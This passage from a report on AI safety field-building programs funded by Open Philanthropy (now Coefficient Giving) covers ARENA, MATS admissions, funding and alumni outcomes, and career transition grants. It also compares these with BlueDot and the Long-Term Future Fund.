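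ARENA is well placed to find out more because it turns away so many people. It received about 980 applications for its fifth, sixth and seventh rounds, and it has test and interview results for many of the applicants. Thomas-Walters wants programs to pool such records and compare people just above and just below the cutoff, but they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis. The nine people who won places in the seventh round but could not attend would be an even closer match for those who attended, though there are too few to show much.

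### Expansion in 2025 and 2026

Both programs have grown in ways that make their cost per participant harder to interpret. BlueDot now runs in-person programs for people who have already decided to work on AI safety, an audience closer to ARENA's. It also now makes grants, offering up to $200,000 for career changes and new projects.

ARENA has meanwhile expanded its teaching material for people who don't attend in London. After the seventh round, its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a new chapter of exercises on how and why models become misaligned. ARENA also added material on interpretability and moved all its material to a new website, where people can study it alone or use it in other courses. It planned to teach the new material in its eighth round and hoped to hire a full-time author in 2026, because it expects current AI safety techniques to become obsolete within months.

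## MATS: the research fellowship

ARENA teaches people to build and run experiments. New researchers also have to learn which experiments are worth running, and most people learn that from someone who already knows. MATS fellows in Berkeley and London learn it by working under a mentor for about three months, and most then get funding to continue for another six to twelve. Only six people named MATS in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, but it is now one of the funder's largest grantees, with about $44 million in grants since 2021.

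### What fellows get

Applicants first fill out a general form, which took most people one or two hours for the summer 2026 program, according to MATS (2026). Depending on the subject and mentor, they may also have to do interviews, take coding tests or submit writing samples. MATS looks for a strong commitment to AI safety, relevant research or technical work, and credible references.

Applicants also choose which mentors they want to work for. In summer 2024 there were 40. One applicant interviewed with twelve of them and got offers from five, which was unusual, then turned them all down for another opportunity (*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*). By summer 2026 MATS had about 100 mentors, from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as Redwood and METR, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

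MATS (2025) offered summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power, which technical projects need for running and training AI models. It has raised these amounts quickly since then:

| Cohort | Length | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 for technical work, $8,000 for other work |

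In its latest call for applicants, for winter 2027, MATS offered technical fellows up to $48,000 for computing over 12 weeks, two and a half times the stipend. MATS also pays for travel and housing and provides an office and weekday lunches and dinners, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

Fellows plan their projects with their mentors and work more independently as the program goes on. Each also has a research manager on MATS's staff. Fellows who show strong potential can continue in the extension, which usually starts about two weeks after the main program ends (MATS, *Summer 2026*). About 75 percent of past fellows have done so, and MATS put the share at over 80 percent in its autumn 2026 call. For most people, MATS lasts between nine and fifteen months.

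### How MATS chose the summer 2026 cohort

An analysis of how MATS selected its tenth cohort describes admissions in much more detail than MATS's calls for applicants do. It appears on a site separate from MATS's own and names no author or publisher. It uses MATS's application records and makes recommendations for the next cohort, so MATS staff or a contractor probably wrote it. Some of its conclusions contradict its own tables, so it is best treated as a working document.

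About 2,200 people applied and MATS made roughly 120 offers. That is 5.5 percent, within the 4 to 7 percent that MATS usually quotes. The process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models graded the remaining applicants against written criteria. The roughly 600 with the highest scores advanced.
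3. Applicants chose particular mentors or research groups, which ranked them. MATS made offers to the people at the top of these rankings.

For empirical research, the score in the second stage was

score = 0.50 × *k* × *R* + 0.35 × (0.50 *M* + 0.30 *E* + 0.20 *A*) + 0.15 × *S*,

where *R* is research skill, *M* machine learning engineering, *E* software engineering, *A* mathematics and *S* soft skills. The multiplier *k* depends on how close an applicant's experience is to the projects they applied for. It is 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighboring area and 0.60 for anything more distant.

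The multiplier can change who gets in. Suppose a physicist from a distant field earns 9 out of 10 on everything, and someone who has already worked on AI safety earns 7.5. The physicist's score is 2.7 + 3.15 + 1.35 = 7.2, so the physicist ranks lower. This makes sense if MATS wants good research within 12 weeks, since the physicist would spend some of that time catching up. It makes less sense if MATS wants to help people change careers, because the person already working on AI safety is more likely to stay in the field without help.

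Nobody can yet know how well these scores predict results over a career. MATS first reviewed applications centrally for the summer 2026 cohort. In earlier rounds, each research group reviewed its own. MATS could compare the scores with mentors' evaluations or later publications, but all the admitted fellows did well on the test, so their scores differ much less than those of the whole pool. A score that is very good at separating strong applicants from weak ones could therefore seem almost useless for ranking fellows. To find out how good it is, MATS would also have to follow some of the applicants it rejected.

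It would have plenty to choose from. Completed applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

### From a Stanford course to MATS

In his letter, Berger writes that the funder made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the program that became MATS. The program's first cohort did not start until the winter of 2021–22, and according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, the December 2019 grant went to Stanford for a different purpose. It allowed Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught "Preventing Human Extinction", to expand student research and start a speaker series. The description mentions neither MATS nor AI.

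MATS came out of what followed:

- In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the $1.5 million that supported the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative for two more years, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*.
- In May 2021 it gave $210,000 for stipends on the initiative's summer research fellowship. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* records the grant.
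- In November 2021 it made the first grants that name MATS, for a two-month program in which students would research AI alignment under a mentor. These came to $195,000, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*.

The 2019 date is right for the Stanford initiative but about two years too early for MATS itself. Berger uses MATS as an example of how early grants can grow in value, and it is a good one. In 2019, though, Open Philanthropy was paying two professors to teach students about catastrophic risks rather than choosing a promising fellowship. Some students connected with the professors' initiative later had the idea for MATS, which succeeded.

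MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By the end of 2025 it had trained more than 450 people, and by early 2026 it had a few dozen full-time staff. In 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. The new autumn cohort has tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations or build the field, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

### The grants

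MATS was not a legal entity until 2024, so other organizations received its grants. The main recipients were BERI, the charity that now holds money for Kairos's student groups, and AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that also received money for ARENA. Open Philanthropy funded the third cohort through both. Conjecture, the company that hosted ARENA, provided London offices for fellows who had started in Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*.

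| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | First cohort | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | BERI | Second cohort | $1,008,127 |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | Extension in London | $457,380 |
| November 2022 | BERI | Third cohort | $2,047,268 |
| around November 2022 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | $1,538,000 |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | Support for MATS | $245,000 |
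| June 2023 | BERI | Fourth cohort | $428,942 |
| around June 2023 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | $1,240,840 |
| November 2023 | BERI | Support for MATS | $2,641,368 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023–24 cohort | $732,631 |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | Sixth and seventh cohorts | $2,381,609 |
| June 2024 | MATS | Sixth and seventh cohorts | $3,382,029 |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | Extension for up to ten mentors and fellows | $709,567 |
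| December 2024 | MATS | Research costs, winter 2024–25 cohort | $660,000 |
| March 2025 | MATS | Project extensions, winter 2024–25 cohort | $2,321,550 |
| May 2025 | MATS | Two-year grant | about $23.6 million |

Most of the earlier amounts come from the funder's own grant pages. These include Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* for the second cohort, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* for the third, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* for the first grant that MATS received directly. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists the March 2025 grant. The amounts for the fourth cohort and for October 2024 come from a copy of the funder's database in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* and *AI Safety Support — MATS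 Program Extension* (2026).

The two-year grant of $23.6 million is larger than the other fifteen rows combined, which total $20.0 million. MATS's *Financial Transparency* supports the grant's size, listing a payment of $11,823,980 from the funder in July 2025, almost exactly half the total. It also lists other payments that do not match any row. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together paid MATS $20.0 million in 2025, about $5.9 million more than the July payment and the March grant account for, so the table is probably missing at least one grant.

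Other donors gave MATS less than $900,000 in cash that year, so about 96 percent came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's share in 2024 was 65 percent, but MATS also received $1.5 million from BERI, which had held MATS's grants until then and was probably passing on money that Open Philanthropy had already given.

Berger's wife joined the MATS staff as a research manager in December 2025, after ten years as a data scientist at Uber. He disclosed the connection in a footnote to his letter. Open Philanthropy had made the two-year grant seven months earlier, so her job cannot have influenced it. The next renewal will be more awkward, because Coefficient Giving will have to decide whether to keep supplying nearly all the income of an organization that employs its chief executive's wife. Outsiders will want to know whether he took part in the decision.

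### What a fellow costs

MATS does not publish a cost per fellow in its calls for applicants, but there are three ways to estimate it:

| Method | Main assumptions | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Grants through March 2025 | $20.0 million paid for every cohort through winter 2024–25, which had about 350 fellows in total | $57,000 |
| Cash received in 2025 | $20.9 million paid for about 200 fellows, with nothing saved for 2026 | $104,000 |
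| Terms for summer 2026 | Stipend and computing budget, plus six more months at the same rate for three-quarters of fellows | $67,500, before housing, meals, travel, offices and staff |

The 350 in the first row is the 450 people trained by the end of 2025 minus about 100 for that summer's cohort. The first estimate is probably a little low because it leaves out other donors. The second is probably too high, since MATS is unlikely to have spent by December all the money it received in July and September. The third assumes that fellows spend their whole computing budget, and some may not. A reasonable guess is around $60,000 per fellow until early 2025 and $70,000 to $100,000 since then.

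A place at MATS costs several times the roughly £10,000 for a place at ARENA, mostly because MATS lasts longer. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six more months, the average fellow spends about 31 weeks in the program. At $57,000, that is about $1,800 a week, compared with £2,000 at ARENA. MATS fellows also do research, some of which would have been worth paying for even if nobody learned anything. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its fellows, with over 7,400 citations.

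None of these estimates includes the mentors' time. If 100 mentors each spent five hours a week on their fellows for 12 weeks, each cohort would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work by experienced researchers. The field has few such people, so the demand on their time may be a bigger drawback than the expense of the stipends.

The two-year grant will not cover MATS's current plans, so MATS will need either more money or smaller cohorts. One year's half of the grant, spread over three cohorts of 110 fellows, is about $36,000 per fellow. On the winter 2027 terms, even a fellow doing non-technical work could receive $43,200 in stipend and computing budget.

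### Where the alumni work

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent, so it must have contacted about 157 people. Of those who replied, 78 percent, or 56 people, were working on AI alignment. What this implies for all 157 depends on the 85 who did not reply:

| If the people who did not reply were... | Number working on alignment | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
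| never working on alignment | 56 | 36% |
| half as likely to be as those who replied | 89 | 57% |
| just as likely | 122 | 78% |
| all working on alignment | 141 | 90% |

Based on the data alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 90 percent. It is probably below 78 percent, because people who left the field have less reason to answer a survey from a program that trained them for it. But even 36 percent is high for a group that included many people at the start of their careers.

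MATS has since claimed a slightly higher figure. In December 2025, it announced on a mailing list that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety. When it advertised the same program on the EA Forum, it gave "about 80%" of alumni without the graduation cutoff. According to Berger's letter, over 80 percent work in the field full time. The first claim is the most careful, since recent graduates may still be on MATS's own extension.

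The 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey. For 80 percent of the 157 people surveyed to be in the field, about 82 percent of those who did not reply would have to be in it, a higher rate than among those who did. The figure could still be right, because some alumni may have found jobs later and "AI safety" covers more jobs than "alignment", including policy and security.

The next survey, in the third quarter of 2025, does not settle the matter. It got 123 replies, perhaps a quarter of all alumni, and MATS chose none of them at random. The selection analysis reports results for the 106 people who had attended since the fourth cohort. Here are its figures with neighboring groups combined:

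| Latest cohort attended | Replies | Published since MATS | Funded since MATS | At an AI safety organization | At a leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth or fifth | 20 | 85% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Sixth | 23 | 74% | 65% | 100% | 78% |
| Seventh | 30 | 73% | 30% | 93% | 73% |
| Eighth | 33 | 36% | 21% | 97% | 94% |

Together, the last two columns imply that 95 percent of respondents worked at an AI safety organization and 81 percent at a leading AI company. The figures cannot both be right if the columns count each person's main employer. Perhaps the categories overlap, or there was a mistake in processing the answers. The written summary instead puts the share at AI safety organizations between 50 and more than 80 percent. None of these numbers is good evidence of where alumni work.

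The publication column is more believable because its figures are higher for cohorts that finished longer ago, as one would expect. MATS surveyed the eighth cohort just as its members were finishing.

MATS also asked how the program had helped. Respondents most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 people), then a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Skill came first in the table, although the written summary says that connections and credentials mattered more. Many people valued MATS partly because it helped them persuade employers, which benefits the fellow but does not necessarily enlarge the field.

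### Apollo Research and who gets the credit

MATS says that around 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that the organization would not exist without MATS. This is about as strong as alumni testimony gets, because a founder knows what he was planning to do before the program, and a whole organization could matter more than dozens of ordinary careers.

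One problem with giving MATS full credit for what Apollo has done is that someone else might have done similar work. Without Apollo, some of its staff and funding might have gone to METR, which was already testing models for dangerous abilities, or to a company founded a year later. In that case, MATS deserves credit only for the difference Apollo made, which could still be large.

The other problem is double counting, as with Neel Nanda's career. If Apollo also needed a particular co-founder and an early grant, there is as much reason to credit the whole company to each of them as to MATS.

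This matters more for Coefficient Giving than for most funders because it pays for so many stages of the same career path. When deciding only whether to keep funding MATS, it can reasonably count all of Apollo in MATS's favor, because the other programs already exist. To judge whether the whole set of programs is worth the money, it should count Apollo once and compare it with their combined cost.

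Hobbhahn's example is also weak evidence about the average founder. Ten percent of 450 alumni is about 45 founders. At $57,000 per fellow, MATS spent roughly $570,000 per founder. If one in five would not have started a company without the program, the cost is about $2.9 million for each founder it created. That would be a good price for another Apollo but not for a startup that closes in a year. Some of the 45 founded companies together, so the number of startups is smaller.

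### Objections to the design

The most serious objection is that MATS sends people to AI companies. Many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a fellow who spends nine months with a mentor there is likely to apply for a job on the same team. Habryka's test for capacity building is whether a program funnels people into places where the incentives favor building stronger AI. That test applies directly to MATS, as does Arnold's complaint that 80,000 Hours was supplying OpenAI with recruits.

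The companies have also given MATS access to their products. MATS estimates that OpenAI's gift in March 2026 was worth about $120,000, Google's in November 2025 about $100,000 and Anthropic's in late 2024 about $35,000. Those sums are too small to make MATS dependent on the companies. The mentors matter more, because they choose the fellows and shape their ideas about which problems are important.

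The best reply is that safety researchers at AI companies can work on the newest models and sometimes influence how their employers use them. Berger counts it as a success that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies. MATS also offers many mentors outside the companies, so fellows have a choice. Whether the reply works depends mostly on how much influence safety teams have. A large safety team will not reassure someone who thinks the company will ignore it when money is at stake.

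Another objection is that MATS favors people who already have credentials and connections. Its requirement for credible references helps applicants who have worked with someone well known, and the multiplier for relevant experience helps those who have already had a chance to do AI safety research. A talented person at a university without well-known AI safety researchers could be at a disadvantage on both criteria.

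There is some evidence in MATS's favor. MATS says successful applicants range from undergraduates to people with careers in industry, and the applicant with five offers found that some common beliefs about what mentors want were wrong. Grading everyone against the same written criteria may also be fairer than having each mentor sort through hundreds of applications, although a language model can favor famous institutions too. The figures on applicants' education don't help much. The share with doctorates seems to have fallen from 28 percent to 8 percent in one round, but the summer 2026 figures add up to only 75 percent, so many answers are probably missing.

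A last worry is that 12 weeks is too short for serious research, and may encourage people to choose small projects they can finish. The extension mostly solves this, since at least three-quarters of fellows get another six to twelve months. MATS also has nearly one mentor for every fellow, so it should avoid the lack of supervision that critics blamed for failed projects at Redwood's REMIX. Time is still short for fellows who do not get an extension, especially in the autumn cohort, which has only ten weeks.

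### Smaller fellowships

MATS rejected about 2,000 applicants in summer 2026. Some of them could apply to smaller fellowships that Open Philanthropy had also funded. ERA, which runs fellowships in Cambridge, England, received $2,344,072 for its AI fellowships in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy. That is about a fifth of what MATS gets per year from its two-year grant.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's summer fellowship is smaller still. Its fellows work with established researchers and attend workshops and seminars, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship*. Each place cost about $23,000 in 2025, less than the stipend and computing budget alone for a MATS fellow in 2026.

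## Grants to individuals for study and career changes

Open Philanthropy also gave money directly to individuals, such as a software engineer who wanted a few months to study machine learning. MATS gives its fellows mentors, an office and a schedule, but these people arranged their own. Open Philanthropy's main program for these grants is now Career Development and Transition Funding, which grew out of several smaller scholarships.

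### The earlier scholarships

The first awards went to few people. In 2018 Open Philanthropy set aside about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers' degrees, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, a copy of the funder's grant record. That May it also gave five people starting careers in biosecurity a total of about $570,000 over three years, or $114,000 each, according to its *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*.

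In 2020 Open Philanthropy added awards for people who wanted careers in AI policy, which appear in *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*. The same year it launched a broader program for people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future and did not qualify for the biosecurity scholarship. *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future* described this program as mainly for graduate study, but Open Philanthropy also paid for internships and independent study. It later opened the program to people at any career stage, gave it its current name and merged the biosecurity scholarship into it.

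| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Degrees for two AI researchers | about $159,000 |
| May 2018 | Biosecurity, five people | about $570,000 |
| March 2020 | AI policy careers | $593,540 |
| February 2021 | Early-career funding | about $1,766,373 |
| January 2022 | Biosecurity scholarships | about $2,426,491 |
| February 2022 | Early-career funding | about $4,830,145 |
| June 2022 | Undergraduate scholarships | about $2,231,208 |
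| November 2022 | Biosecurity scholarships | about $352,312 |
| 2022–2024 | Career development and transitions | $6,725,013 |

The 2021 amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. Open Philanthropy nearly tripled it a year later. But its biosecurity awards fell from the $2.4 million listed in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)* to the $352,312 it awarded in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed.

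The grants in the table total $19.7 million, or $14.8 million if the last row already includes the grants of February 2022. The table probably misses some rounds. Even so, the funder has clearly spent much less on individuals than the roughly $44 million it has given MATS.

### The undergraduate scholarship

The undergraduate scholarship paid for bright, altruistic students from abroad to attend leading universities in the United States and Britain. Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* says it was only for international students because they can get far fewer scholarships and because most of the American universities on the program's list consider their ability to pay in admissions. Outside funding therefore improved a student's chance of getting in. Open Philanthropy did not normally fund students at Harvard, MIT or five other institutions that ignore ability to pay and meet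 admitted students' full financial need.

Applicants wrote three short essays, and finalists had an interview. Successful applicants to American universities who met the main deadline also got one-to-one admissions counseling. In 2022–23 Open Philanthropy offered seven scholarships. It then raised its standard and expected to offer between two and six the next year. It later closed the program permanently.

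The cost is easier to understand from an objection that one reader made. The reader put four years at Harvard at more than $300,000 and thought the same sum would put 50 students through leading African universities. At that price, the $2,231,208 given in Open Philanthropy's *Undergraduate Scholarships 2022* would cover about seven full degrees. (Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Undergraduate Scholarships (2022)* gives a slightly higher estimate of $2,249,468 for the same awards.)

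The reader's comparison is fair if the aim is to educate as many people as possible, but Open Philanthropy was trying to find a few exceptional people. It therefore had to believe an elite degree would greatly increase what they could do. A student who started in 2024 will graduate in 2027 or 2028, so Bergal's concession about time applies especially strongly to this program.

### Why the funder moved to shorter grants

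Open Philanthropy also gave people money with very few conditions through its Century Fellowship, which paid at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development. Open Philanthropy assessed applicants more than their plans, and fellows could work on whatever they thought best for the long-term future. Those who lost interest could leave at any time and keep three months' extra pay.

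Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for the Century Fellowship in September 2023. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* attributes the decision mainly to the program's design, not to the funding shortage at the time. Staff had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases. Career Development and Transition Funding grants fit that view, except those that pay for long degrees.

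### Applying for a grant

People in any country and at any career stage can apply at any time. The examples in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study how AI models work internally, a management consultant who wants three months to explore new jobs, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. The grants can also pay for law school or an unpaid internship.

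An application consists of:

- a proposal of up to 250 words;
- a personal statement of up to 250 words;
- a budget of up to half a page;
- a CV of up to two pages, along with any university transcripts;
- answers to a few other questions.

The old biosecurity scholarship allowed 500 words for each of the two statements. Coefficient Giving may ask for more information, hold a short video interview or consult outside advisers. It aims to decide within six weeks but does not promise to, and it may decide sooner for applicants who need an early answer.

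Open Philanthropy judges applications by three main criteria. First, it prefers people who have engaged deeply with catastrophic risks or the long-term future and are able to contribute to work on them. Second, the activity must lead toward a career in which the applicant could plausibly make such a contribution. The plan may be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, as long as the applicant has thought it through. Third, the grant must make a difference, usually because the applicant cannot get enough funding elsewhere. A doctoral student whose university funding restricts their research or requires a lot of teaching may still qualify.

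The third test only partly addresses whether applicants would have changed careers without the grant. It can exclude people who already have another grant, but others might have used savings or studied in the evenings. The first test makes this more likely because it favors people who have thought hard about AI risk, and they are often already moving into the field.

### A sample six-month budget

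The budget below is a made-up example for someone leaving a job to study full time in an American city. It totals $30,000 because Open Philanthropy used that sum in its rules for grantees as an example for six months of self-study.

| Item | Monthly | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and bills | $1,700 | $10,200 |
| Food, transport and other living costs | $1,100 | $6,600 |
| Health insurance | $500 | $3,000 |
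| Money set aside for tax | $700 | $4,200 |
| Desk in a shared office | $300 | $1,800 |
| Computing for practice projects | $250 | $1,500 |
| One trip to a conference or workshop | | $1,200 |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | | $1,500 |
| **Total** | | **$30,000** |

A software engineer who earned $150,000 a year would give up $75,000 in salary over the six months, and the grant would replace only two-fifths of it. The career change costs the funder little partly because the applicant loses the other $45,000.

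Grantees also have to return money or extend the grant if their circumstances change. If the engineer took a half-time job for the last two months, Open Philanthropy would by default spread the same $30,000 over seven months so the engineer could make up the hours. If the engineer did not want the extension, Open Philanthropy would expect $5,000 back. Someone who took a full-time job after three months would return half of the grant.

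These rules keep the funder from paying for time that someone else already pays for. They do not penalize grantees for finding a job early, since a salary would normally be worth more than the remaining grant.

### Alexandra Souly and Bryce Cai

Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, decided to change careers after taking a BlueDot course. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation. She then interned at a research center at Berkeley, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how easily people can get around an AI model's safety training. She has since spent two years at the UK's AI Security Institute, where she tests new models before release and now looks for signs that they are misaligned.

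Bryce Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a startup that made biology software easier to use. After a period of poor health in 2023, he reconsidered his career with advice from 80,000 Hours and others. Coefficient Giving funded three to six months of living expenses and a week's visit to Constellation in Berkeley. He had planned to work through introductory AI safety projects, but when the nonprofit SecureBio offered him an internship, Coefficient Giving let him change his plan. At SecureBio he built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and then took a full-time job there.

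Cai estimates that without the grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later, a modest claim and more informative than most testimonials. Coefficient Giving provides no similar estimate for Souly. The capacity-building team also funds BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Constellation, so the double counting that complicates Neel Nanda's case could happen here too.

The four recipients Coefficient Giving chose to feature all now have relevant jobs or research positions. Because it selected these examples, they don't show what share of its grants succeeded.

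### What the totals leave out

Coefficient Giving publishes the total amount of these grants, which Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* put at $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024. That figure includes the $5,041,645 reported in October 2024 in an earlier version, Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. Coefficient Giving's program page does not give the number of grants, the acceptance rate or the share of recipients who later found work in the field.

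The number of recipients is uncertain. The total would cover about 220 grants at $30,000 each, but only 67 at $100,000 each, a plausible price for a degree.

For a recent call on effective giving and careers, Coefficient Giving did publish such counts, reporting that 474 organizations or projects applied, 111 reached a second stage, and 28 organizations (about 6 percent) won grants from the fund running the call. Individuals deserve more privacy than organizations, but publishing a count would not identify anyone.

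The funder should also already have some employment data, because grantees must report any job or other income during the grant. It knows at least how many found full-time work before the grant ended. A short survey a year later could cover the rest.

Mathieu Putz, who works on the capacity-building team, guesses that most recipients find a paid position in less than a year. He sees the applications and probably hears from many grantees, so his guess deserves some weight, but people who failed to find work have less reason to keep in touch with the funder.

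### BlueDot's role in 2026

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact but make the final decisions itself. BlueDot's grants for career changes, which range from $20,000 to $200,000, overlap with Coefficient Giving's but work differently. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* reports $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000.

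| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a decision | six weeks | about two weeks |
| Degrees | yes, including doctorates | generally not |
| Supervision | notice of changes in income or study | weekly updates and regular check-ins |
| Other funding | applicants should lack an adequate alternative | applicants explain what the money would change |
| Location | any country | excludes more than 20 countries, including India and China |

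BlueDot does not usually pay for degrees because it thinks most people have more direct routes to useful work. Souly's master's degree appears to be an exception. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects AGI in the early 2030s.

Joint evaluation could save applicants from filling in two forms, and BlueDot may know a former student much better than a grantmaker can from reading 250 words. But BlueDot could also be biased toward its own students, whose later jobs help it advertise its courses. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money BlueDot has raised, so BlueDot's opinion is not fully independent. The arrangement was meant to be short, so it has probably ended, and neither organization seems to have published its results.

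### The case for paying people to switch

Fear about money can stop people from making a career change that is clearly a good idea. Cai said the grant took a large weight off his back. Without such grants, people with savings or rich parents could afford six months of study or an unpaid internship, while equally able people could not. The grants also reach mid-career professionals, whom student groups mostly miss.

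BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, a page about a planned program of this kind, goes further and says the field's biggest bottleneck, ahead of ideas and funding, is getting the right people to commit fully. If that is right, a grant is a cheap way to remove the bottleneck, since it needs no office, teachers or mentors.

How cheap depends on whether the grants change careers or only speed them up. Suppose the funder gives ten people $30,000 each, at a cost of $300,000, and seven of them end up in the field:

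| | Some careers changed | Careers only sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Would never have switched, and work ten years | 2 people | 0 people |
| Would have switched four months later | 5 people | 7 people |
| Do not enter the field | 3 people | 3 people |
| Extra work | 21.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Cost of each extra year | about $13,800 | about $128,600 |

In this invented example, two people account for nearly all of the benefit. In the second column, an extra year of work costs more than $76,800, which is what a year of MATS's newest stipend would cost. That could still be worth paying for someone whose work is urgent. Cai's own estimate would put him in the row for people who would have switched later.

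### The case against

The most obvious problem is a lack of supervision. A MATS fellow has a mentor and a research manager who will notice if a project isn't making progress. Someone studying alone on a Coefficient Giving grant may have neither, and can spend months on the wrong material without finding out. BlueDot's weekly updates would reveal some of these mistakes, but a program officer reading reports cannot replace an experienced researcher. The best grants may therefore be ones like Cai's, which cover living costs until the person can join an organization.

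The grants also leave people insecure. According to Putz, they are one-off by default, most last less than a year, and the team sometimes tells independent researchers that it is unlikely to renew. A critic who replied to him advised people not to quit a job for one year's funding, because changing careers often takes longer and a second year might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities. The critic recommended asking for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder as a backup, and feared that people who run out of money will take whatever job is available, often at a large AI company.

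Putz answered that grantees know the terms when they accept, which is true and makes the arrangement fair, but no less risky. A longer grant would reduce the risk but also pay for more months of unproductive study by people not suited to the work. That seems a good reason to keep first grants short and decide quickly on extensions for people who are doing well.

Grants to individuals don't create jobs, so if AI safety has too few openings, funding more career changers will increase competition for them.

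### The Long-Term Future Fund as an alternative

For years, people who wanted this kind of money could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations and made many small grants to individuals. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* includes a machine-written summary of the fund's 2023 figures, which are unverified but more complete than Coefficient Giving's. That year the fund gave away $6.67 million, with a median grant of $25,000. It accepted 19.3 percent of applications and aimed to decide within 21 days. By these figures, it gave about as much in one year as Career Development and Transition Funding gave in three, although its money also paid for research and other projects.

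EA Funds, which ran the fund alongside others for the effective altruism movement, acknowledged in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had waited too long for an answer. It also stopped making grants for two months in the summer of 2025, as it had warned in *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*. Slow answers are particularly hard on career changers, who may have to give notice at work, sign a lease or turn down another offer before they know whether they have the money. Coefficient Giving's six-week target is twice as long as the fund's was, but applicants can plan around a six-week wait if Coefficient Giving keeps to it.

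The fund's managers have stepped back and decided to close it, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Some will keep making grants part time elsewhere. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which is open to individuals and started with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quick and reliable answers and quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why.

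The old fund depended partly on Open Philanthropy, which had matched $3.5 million of donations to it by December 2023, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. But its managers made their own decisions, so an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could get a second opinion. Unless the new fund raises much more money, career changers will depend mainly on Coefficient Giving, directly or through BlueDot.

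## From the Technology Policy Fellowship to the Horizon Institute

Career grants leave people to find their own jobs, which is especially hard in Washington for anyone who has never worked in policy. Open Philanthropy had already given people money to study for AI policy careers. In 2021 it set up the Technology Policy Fellowship, which also trained people, introduced them to offices that might take them, and paid their salaries once they had a job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, now runs the program. Its fellows have worked for several of the senators who led the effort to write AI law.

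### The first fifteen fellows

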